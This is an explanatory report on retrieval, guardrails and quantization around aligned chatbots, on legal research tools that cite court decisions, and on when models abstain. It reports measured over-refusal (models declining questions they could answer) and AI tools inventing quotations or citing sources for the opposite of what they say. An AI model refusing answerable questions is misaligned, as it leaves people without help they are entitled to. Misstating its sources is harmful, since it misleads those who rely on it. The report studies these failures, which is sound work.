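# Retrieval, guardrails and quantization added to aligned language models

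## What is added to a chatbot after its safety training

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. An aligned language model is one that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most chatbots run on aligned models, but often with changes made after that training. A company that puts a chatbot on its website will usually give it documents to answer from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The company may also add filters, called guardrails, around the model, and it may run a quantized copy of the model, whose numbers take up less memory. The people who make these changes are often not the people who tested whether the model was safe.

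### Tokens, weights and the prompt

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The prompt is all the text the model receives before it replies. It includes the user's message, the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and anything else the operator's software inserts. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token on the list. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token until the reply is complete.

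The weights are the numbers this computation uses. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them.

With *x* for the prompt, *W* for the weights and *M* for the model, the reply *y* is a draw from a probability distribution:

*y* ~ *M*(*x*; *W*)

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked.

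### How a model learns to refuse

Training on raw text alone produces a model that continues any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers change this in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning they collect prompts with the replies they want, and adjust *W* to make those replies more probable, token by token. Formally, the training minimises

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *W*),

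summed over the tokens of each reply and averaged over the examples. Nothing in the formula refers to harm. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, then a refusal becomes the probable continuation of requests like that one. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

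Further training usually works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls the method well established but warns that the ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Direct preference optimization starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 such pairs, covering writing and instruction following as well as safety. The model's developers compared two sources for the preferred refusals. The model was unlikely to produce the refusals written by people, and training on them made it refuse more often and damaged its other abilities. Refusals that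 the model had generated itself, under a special instruction, did not have these side effects, so the developers used those.

Refusal is therefore a tendency stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, not a separate rule in the code that looks up forbidden topics and stops the reply. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistent this tendency is by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (starting values for the random choices). Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label varied with the seed alone rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to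 23.6% at temperature one.

Some of these changes are only moves between partial and full compliance, and some are labelling errors. Error is a less likely explanation for the differences between topics. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable, but 89% of the 112 about copyrighted text were. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the boundary vague for copyright. If so, refusal is weakest where the training examples were least clear, and it may be weak for the same reason on prompts unlike any of them.

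### A help assistant with three additions

Suppose that a company selling kitchen appliances wants a help assistant on its website, and downloads an open aligned model to build it.

The model was trained before the company wrote its current guarantee terms, and it has never had access to customers' orders. So the company adds retrieval. When a customer asks how long the guarantee on a dishwasher lasts, a component called the retriever searches the company's documents for the best matches, and the software places them in the prompt between an instruction and the question. The model now receives

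*x*′ = *T*(*x*, *D*),

where *D* stands for the retrieved documents and *T* for the template that joins them to the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give the usual reasons for doing this: answers with a basis in source documents contain fewer inventions, the information can be updated without retraining the model, and the reply can say where a statement came from.

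Sooner or later, somebody will also ask the assistant for something that has nothing to do with dishwashers and that the company would not want to see under its name. Guardrails are meant to catch such requests and any unsafe replies. An input guardrail, *g*ᵢₙ(*x*), labels the question as safe or unsafe before the model answers. An output guardrail, *g*ₒᵤₜ(*x*, *y*), labels the reply in the light of the question. The software around them can then block the exchange, change the reply or report it to staff. Guardrails leave the model's weights unchanged. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can update a guardrail independently of the model and fit it to an existing system without retraining anything. The paper also notes that many guardrails are themselves language models. Such a guardrail has its own weights and prompt, and it can be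 as sensitive to a change in that prompt as the model it protects.

Then there is the bill. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model of 117 billion weights occupies some 234 gigabytes, more than any single one of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres can hold. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a nearby value from a short list, which at 4 bits has sixteen entries. The file shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size. The assistant then runs on

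*W* + *E*

where *E* is the rounding error, the difference between the rounded weights and the original ones. Retrieved documents differ from one question to the next. *E* does not: whoever makes the quantized copy fixes it once, and it is present in every reply that the copy ever gives.

With all three additions in place, a customer's question passes through *g*ᵢₙ, *M*(*x*′; *W* + *E*) generates the reply, and *g*ₒᵤₜ checks that reply before the customer sees anything.

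### Who adds them, and since when

The name retrieval-augmented generation comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, and in 2025 An and colleagues described the technique as widespread. In 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a guard model that many experiments still use, and by 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated guardrails as the normal second layer of defence behind safety training. Quantization has also become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the history of Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, and found that quantized models' share of downloads among the most popular models rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025.

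Whoever builds the product usually adds the retrieval and guardrails. OpenAI says some companies that adopt gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models in its own services. It called its report on gpt-oss a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems.

Quantized copies often come from yet another party. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who repackage other developers' models, including by quantizing them; three such groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a third party can often make a 4-bit copy with a single command, and usually only capability is checked afterwards. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, examined the official library of Ollama, a popular program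 for running models on one's own computer, and found no record of even a functional test on the pages or in the files. Seven of the 305 files she tested could solve at most six of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. All seven were heavily compressed copies of small models, so the result is not an estimate for quantization in general. It does show that a broken file can go unnoticed in an official library, and a change in refusals is much harder to notice than a model that does not work.

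A company that rents a model instead of downloading it may not know which additions it is getting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 providers, 23 of which offered the same DeepSeek models. It lists safety filters and quantization among the things that can vary behind one model name. It measures differences in price, speed and compatibility, but not how much refusals vary between providers.

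This division of labour has exceptions. OpenAI itself quantized most of the weights in its gpt-oss models during post-training, so the models learned to refuse with those weights already rounded. For these models, the published file is the same as the tested one until somebody compresses it further.

### True, grounded, harmless, refused

Suppose the retriever finds last year's guarantee page, which gives two years for dishwashers, but the company has since extended the guarantee to three. The assistant tells the customer two years. This answer is grounded, because the supplied document supports it, but it is false. It is not a refusal, and it is harmless by the standard of safety tests because it helps nobody hurt anyone, though the customer may miss out on a free repair. A filter for dangerous content would let it through, and so would a check against the document.

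Other combinations of these properties are possible. If the model had ignored the page and guessed three years, its answer would have been true but ungrounded. If a customer asked how to run a pressure cooker with the safety lock disabled, the model might give a correct procedure from a repair manual, and that answer would be true, grounded and harmful.

Refusal and safety are different properties, though people easily confuse them. Declining to answer the dishwasher question would be over-refusal and would protect no one. An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieved documents partly because it was bad at extracting answers from them and so often declined to answer. A reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful, either. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, had two people label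 refusal and harm separately in replies to harmful requests, and used the labels to correct automatic measurements for eight small models. With 4-bit weights, refusals fell by 3.6 percentage points but harmful compliance rose by only 2.6, so counting refusals alone would have overstated the damage.

### Judge models

Larsen's experiment produced 70,080 replies, too many for a person to read carefully. Like most researchers in this field, he used a judge model, a language model that labels replies, for example as harmful or unsupported. Judges err in both directions. Kaya compared one with blind human labels on replies to harmful requests from a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B. The judge labeled 21.1% of the replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that began like a refusal, turned to compliance and then hit the length limit. The human labels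 included harmful content that had clearly begun, while the judge tended to count only what was already there. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, a human check of 500 labels found 43 replies that the judge had wrongly marked as unsafe. They opened with a clear refusal and then harmlessly explained why the request was dangerous. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting violence than unsafe financial advice. Simpler methods also make mistakes. Abbas and colleagues tried detecting refusals with a list of common phrases. In a sample that deliberately included known failures, the list caught a third of the refusals that human annotators had marked. Outside those cases, it caught 60%. It missed some refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe that was not in the list.

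The reliability of a comparison between an original model and a changed one depends mainly on whether the judge errs equally on both. Suppose the true share of harmful replies rises from 20% to 30%, and the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one. It will report a rise from 16% to 24%, which is too small but in the right direction. If the change also alters the style of the replies, so that the judge catches only half of the harmful ones afterwards, it will report 15%, and a real deterioration will look like a slight improvement. Abbas and colleagues make this argument about quantization. This is a practical concern because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audited judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, found that they become unreliable on text unlike that used to validate them, such as the output of a different model or the distorted replies that some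 attacks produce. Results that rest on a judge alone, without human labels for both versions, are therefore less certain than their reported precision suggests.

### The conditions of a safety test

A developer who reports that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests has measured *M*(*x*; *W*) for the requests in the test and for one set of weights. In most tests, *x* is a bare question. An and colleagues observe that safety research has concentrated on models without retrieval, and Kaya observes that the models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the ones that developers evaluated. The appliance company's assistant answers from *x*′ with *W* + *E*, behind guardrails tested on a third kind of input. It might be less safe than the original model, or safer, since a good filter can block harmful answers that the model fails to withhold. The 99% figure is not enough to tell which.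 For each addition, the question is how much of the measured safety carries over to the system that customers use.

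## Legal research with retrieved documents

Law is a good field for testing whether retrieval makes a model's answers more accurate, because legal answers must cite sources that other people can look up. It is also a hard one, because a court decision can be genuine and on the right subject but no longer be the law.

### From a question to a cited answer

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval on Canadian court decisions. One example is a question that a tenant in Ontario might ask: "What are my rights if my landlord enters my apartment without notice?"

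The software splits the documents into passages before a user asks a question. The decisions in Zhao and colleagues' collection average 7,550 words, so a prompt can hold parts of many decisions but not the full text of all of them. The researchers tried maximum passage lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 characters, with an overlap of 128 characters between neighbouring passages. Splitting can introduce the first errors. A cut may separate a rule from its exception, and in one case a model gave a rule the wrong section number because a page header appeared in front of the text.

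The retriever then scores every passage against the question. An older method, BM25, counts shared words. For each word *t* in the question, it adds

IDF(*t*) · *f* · (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ · (1 − *b* + *b* · *L*/*L*ₐᵥ))

to the score of the passage. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length, *L*ₐᵥ is the average length, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants that the operator chooses. IDF(*t*) is large for rare words and small for common ones, so "landlord" counts for more than "my". Repetition brings diminishing returns: with *k*₁ = 1.5 and a passage of average length, ten occurrences of a word add only about 2.2 times as much as one. The weakness of BM25 is vocabulary. A judge who writes "lessor" and "rental unit" shares no words with a tenant who writes "landlord" and "apartment".

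Embeddings get around this. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The retriever compares the question's vector **q** with the passage's vector **d**, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**q**, **d**) = **q** · **d** / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the match. But a passage can resemble a question without being legally relevant. One test question came from someone whose ex-partner kept entering the house uninvited. Two of the embedding retrievers returned a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's trailer without permission. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial research tools, describes a similar mistake. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact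 in criminal cases, one tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

The software keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, often ten. If *k* is ten and the decisive passage ranks eleventh, it never reaches the model. A larger *k* makes that less likely but fills the prompt with weaker matches. Models also often overlook material in the middle of a long input, as Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems. Some systems add a reranker, a further model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and sorts the candidates again. Others have the model draft an answer and then use the draft as a new search query, because it is more likely than the tenant's question to contain the words judges use.

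Finally, the software fills in the prompt template. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the prompt instructs the model to use only the passages and very general legal knowledge, to describe what courts have decided in similar cases, and to say where the evidence is insufficient. Each passage begins with its citation, which the model must copy exactly. The model then generates the answer, including the citations, token by token. Nothing in this computation links a sentence to its source passage, so the model can attach the wrong citation to a correct statement, or misread a passage and cite it correctly.

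### Why a passage in the prompt helps

Without retrieval, the model has to reconstruct a fact from whatever trace its training texts left in the weights. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the year of a court decision. A famous case such as *Brown v. Board of Education* appears in many texts, so the model will probably produce the right year. An obscure case may have left almost no trace, but the model still has to produce a year, so it produces a plausible one. When the date is in the prompt, the model can copy it, which is much easier.

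A model's weights still affect its answers when it works from retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues warn that if the training texts mostly stated a general rule, the model may apply it even when a retrieved passage states a special one.

The researchers also looked for the causes of the errors by comparing each false answer with the list of documents the tool displayed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the false answers from Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, but to only 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The most common cause for Westlaw was faulty reasoning about the documents, which contributed to 61% of its false answers and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. These figures are informed guesses, because one answer can have several causes and the researchers could not see exactly which passages each model received. If they are roughly right, a better retriever would have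 helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

### Grounded claims and true claims

To measure how closely an answer follows its documents, Zhao and colleagues split it into atomic claims, short statements that somebody could check one at a time. Groundedness is the share of these claims that the evidence supports:

*G* = (number of claims that at least one supplied passage supports) / (number of claims)

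In an invented example, the tenant's question is answered using two retrieved passages. Under the first, a 2011 decision, a landlord must give 24 hours' written notice except in an emergency, and a text message counts as written notice. In the second, from 2014, a tribunal orders a landlord to pay a tenant $500. The retriever did not find a 2019 appeal that overruled the 2011 decision on text messages, so that part of the decision is no longer law.

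| Claim in the answer | Supported by a passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord must give 24 hours' written notice. | yes | yes |
| An emergency is an exception. | yes | yes |
| A text message counts as written notice. | yes | no |
| A tribunal ordered a landlord to pay $5,000. | no | no |
| A tenant can apply to the tribunal without a lawyer. | no | yes |

Three of the five claims have support, so *G* = 0.6. Three are also true, but not the same three. If the model had left out the claim about applying without a lawyer, groundedness would have risen to 0.75, but the tenant would have lost a useful fact. Finding the 2019 appeal might not change the score, because the formula requires only one supporting passage and the 2011 decision would still provide it.

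### CanLegalRAGBench

Zhao and colleagues had no access to real questions put to legal assistants, for privacy reasons, so they generated similar ones. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a court decision and a description of a user, and had it write a question that the decision could answer. The model then varied each question, sometimes changing the point of view and sometimes a small fact. Half of the variations imitated lawyers and the other half lay people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, removed about 20% of the questions as nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable.

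Law students and a paralegal then searched for relevant cases with ordinary legal search tools and marked the important passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer from those passages, and the annotators checked and edited it. This produced 532 questions with expert answers, based on 588 documents. Adding other decisions as distractors brought the search collection to 1,117 documents.

The researchers compared 46 retrieval set-ups. The best BM25 set-up placed 19% of the experts' documents among its first ten results. The best set-up overall, which combined a Gemini embedding model with repeated searching, placed 46% among the first ten and 63% among the first 25. These figures understate the quality of retrieval. Some questions had as many as 23 correct documents, too many to fit in the first ten results. There may also be several good cases for one legal point, and when experts reviewed the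 results for 30 questions, they judged some of the documents counted as wrong to be relevant. The vocabulary problem also affected embeddings. Without refinements such as reranking, every system ranked documents better for questions in a lawyer's style than in a lay person's.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Gemma 4-E4B and Qwen 3.5-9B, then wrote answers. In one condition, they received the results of a real search. In the other, the software searched only the documents that the experts had chosen, so every passage came from a correct source. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured groundedness and also what the researchers call accuracy, the share of an answer's claims that the expert's answer supports.

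| Model | Groundedness, correct documents | Groundedness, real search | Accuracy, correct documents | Accuracy, real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.4% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 79.8% | 74.5% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 74.9% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

When a real search replaced the correct documents, each model's accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points, but its groundedness fell by only 2 to 5. This is expected given how groundedness is defined, since a model that faithfully summarises the wrong cases still scores well. An operator who monitors only groundedness may therefore hardly notice a bad retriever.

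A claim missing from the expert's answer lowers the accuracy score but isn't necessarily false. Qwen's answers averaged 14,685 characters and the experts' 3,884. The researchers read 25 of the claims that had lowered Qwen's accuracy and found that 20 were too detailed or irrelevant and only two were invented. Some of the drop with real search must also come from answers that relied on different but acceptable cases.

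Groundedness is also hard to measure. The judge found no support for 20% to 25% of the claims even when the models had the correct documents, and for 23% to 29% with real search. The researchers read 25 of these unsupported claims from Gemini's answers with real search. About 60% were harmless, such as a sentence restating the question or drawing several cases together. The other 40% were real errors. In one, a long decision said that the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications prevented a certain disclosure, and the model cited it for the opposite. In another, the model attributed a British Columbia decision to the courts of Yukon, where the question came from. For Gemma with correct documents, 58% of the sampled claims were real errors. Multiplying these shares by each model's rate of unsupported claims suggests that about 9% of Gemini's claims and 12% of Gemma's were false or misattributed.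 Zhao and colleagues give a range of 8% to 29%. Samples of 25 don't justify a narrower range, because ten errors in such a sample could easily have been six or fourteen.

All three models are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models may misread fewer passages, but they would still depend on what the retriever finds.

### The Stanford test of commercial tools

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American legal publishers, began to sell research assistants built on retrieval and advertised them as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in the spring of 2024.

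The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The set contained 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and, for comparison, put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. People with legal training, rather than a judge model, graded every answer. On a sample of 48, a fourth person agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

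An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no citations for its key statements. *Trust But Verify*, a lawyers' guide to AI research, gives the figures for GPT-4. The last column below gives the hallucinated share of answers after excluding incomplete ones.

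| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But for Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, most or all of the advantage came from giving fewer complete answers. When they did answer, they were hardly more reliable than GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly better on the answers it gave. The comparison is also slightly biased against GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which makes a model less likely to answer "I don't know."

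These percentages are measured per answer, so they are not comparable with the per-claim percentages from CanLegalRAGBench. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so length probably explains part but not all of the gap between them.

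The companies objected to the study. Its first version had tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) printed statements in which the company replied that this was the wrong product for such questions. The researchers answered that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the right one. The company then granted access, and that product did worse, hallucinating almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI, as LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported. Thomson Reuters responded that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests on the kinds of question customers ask, and that the study included types it rarely or never saw. LexisNexis said that its own data pointed to a much lower hallucination rate, and explained that a linked citation is one the user can open and review.

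The objection about question types has some merit. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they say the rates they found are not estimates for everyday use. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Even a tool with 90% accuracy gives an inaccurate answer to one question in ten, which is far from avoiding hallucinations.

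### Tests since 2024

The products in the Stanford test are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the figures predate LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which it dates to August 2025.

*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions from American law firms. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI, and lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing who had written them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The legal products' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, for which they scored six points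 higher on average. Participants scored 14 points lower on average on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

The 65% from 2024 and the 80% from 2025 can't be compared directly, because the questions were different and graders could give partial credit. ChatGPT also searched the web by default, so the test had no model without retrieval and could not measure how much retrieval contributed. The test also left out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vendors took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. The results make it plausible that good legal tools had become much more accurate by mid-2025, but they provide no new error rate for Westlaw or LexisNexis.

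Mishra and colleagues describe a move from a single search to systems in which the model generates each query, uses the results to search again and determines when to stop. This helps when one court decision cites another that the first search could not have found, but an early false conclusion can misdirect every later search.

### How citations fail

A citation can fail because the source does not exist. In 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers whose briefs contained more than 24 fake citations. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* treats the citations as inventions of AI. Retrieval is well suited to preventing this failure because the model can copy citations from real documents and ordinary software can look each one up in a database. The promise of hallucination-free linked citations covers only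 whether the cited sources exist.

More often in the Stanford test, the source was real but did not support the claim. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. Courts now see this failure too. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 opinion from the Sixth Circuit, the cases cited in a lawyer's briefs were real, but three quotations from them were not, and the briefs misrepresented what two of the cases had decided. The lawyer conceded that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked the draft adequately. A database lookup would have passed all of these citations, so a person or a program has to compare the claim with the text of the source.

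Even that comparison can miss that a real source is no longer good law. Asked which standard applies in abortion cases, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a later, still valid case that described *Casey*. In another answer, it presented a rule on vehicle searches as current and cited the decision that had abolished it. Catching such errors requires information from outside the passage about how later courts treated the decision. Legal publishers keep these records, and Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's assistant used the flags to suppress citations to overruled cases but not the statements based on them. They found several answers that repeated an overruled rule without a citation, so the reader had no source to check.

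## Questions whose answer is missing from the documents

A retriever returns its best matches whether or not any of them contains the answer. Suppose a customer of the appliance company asks how long the guarantee lasts on a dishwasher bought second-hand from a neighbour. The company's documents give three years for new dishwashers and one year for refurbished ones, but contain nothing about private resale. The model should reply that the documents do not cover this case. This reply is an abstention, which means the model declines to answer because it lacks information, not because the request is harmful.

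Abstaining is easier when the documents are unrelated to the question. A page on cleaning ovens contains no length of time that could be mistaken for an answer. The guarantee pages contain two, close to words from the question, and the prompt tells the model to answer from those pages. The model also has to rule out every passage and every combination of passages to conclude that there is no answer, while one passage can be enough to show that there is one.

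### The same questions with better and worse documents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a paper mainly about harmful requests, first tests five open models on 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE. This question set comes with its own passages, so researchers can control what a model receives instead of depending on a retriever. The models were tested in three conditions: with no documents, with the passages containing the answer ("oracle"), and with distracting passages added and a limited amount of text containing the answer ("mixed").

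| Model | No documents | Oracle | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% |

The models could answer almost none of these questions from memory, so nearly all the accuracy in the oracle column comes from the documents. Most of that accuracy is lost in the mixed column, either because the documents no longer contained the answer or because the model missed it among the distractors.

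The averages do not separate these causes, but comparing the models helps. Suppose distractors did no harm, so that a model reached its oracle accuracy when the answer was present and its no-documents accuracy otherwise. Gemma's 30.2% would then mean the answer was present for about 29% of the questions, while the same calculation for Llama gives 19%. If both models received the same passages, these shares cannot both be right, and Llama must have missed answers that were in its prompt.

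An oracle score therefore measures how a product would perform with a perfect retriever. A model's 90% is of little use to a company choosing a model unless the company knows how often its own retriever finds the right passage. Accuracy also gives "the documents don't say" the same zero as an invented guarantee, although the difference between those answers is what matters most to the customer with the second-hand dishwasher.

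### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish errors caused by bad documents from errors in using good ones. They define a question *Q* and documents *C* as having sufficient context if and only if some answer *A*′ is plausible given the information in *C*. One of their examples asks which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

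Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can do it while a customer is waiting. However, *A*′ may be false. Groundedness, the measure from the legal tests, has the same limitation, but it can be judged only once an answer exists, while sufficiency can be judged beforehand.

To automate the judgment of whether documents are sufficient to answer a question, the researchers first labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and documents by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Searching the text for the correct answer agreed with 81%, and this method needs an answer key. The researchers then used Gemini to label standard benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Some of the errors counted against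 models on such benchmarks must therefore come from the documents.

On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, the models gave these results:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Abstained, insufficient documents | Correct, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
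| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

Only 52 pairs had insufficient documents, so each pair changes a model's score by about two percentage points and the ranking of the models is not reliable. The general pattern is more reliable. Claude was the most careful model when the documents were sufficient, yet it answered wrongly more than a third of the time when they were not. On the larger benchmarks, wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions, especially for questions that combine several facts.

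The models also abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is intended, since many of the documents contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect the rest comes from false confidence that any context produces, relevant or not.

Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the larger benchmarks, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model could answer without the documents, or the documents supplied one missing fact and the model could fill in the rest.

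### Later tests

These models date from 2024. Later experiments used different questions, so they can show whether the pattern holds but can't confirm the percentages. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, found that many models still filled gaps with plausible but unsupported statements. Most models properly abstained when a passage was cut short, but they often invented an answer when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed enough to answer it.

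Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found what looks like the opposite. He gave three small open models, all quantized to 4 bits, five passages that a retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. When explicitly told to abstain if the context was not enough, the models answered at most 3% of the questions.

Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. Setiawan told the models to use only the passages and required every reply to include a field reading either "answer" or "abstain". Joren and colleagues used a general prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and many of their documents contained part of the chain of facts. An explicit option to abstain seems to stop most guessing when the answer is clearly missing, but it may help less when the documents contain part of the answer.

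An instruction to abstain can also make a model decline questions it could answer, and a company that counts only wrong answers would record these abstentions as successes. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction eliminated wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. LIT-RAGBench measured the same kind of error at 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.0% for Qwen3-235B. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions whose answer the retriever had found.

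### How much leading models guess

How readily a model guesses varies widely even among the strongest models of late 2026. The best recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a testing firm's benchmark of 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models receive no documents and cannot search. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test as one without tools, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as measuring recall. The benchmark defines a model's hallucination rate as

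*H* = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

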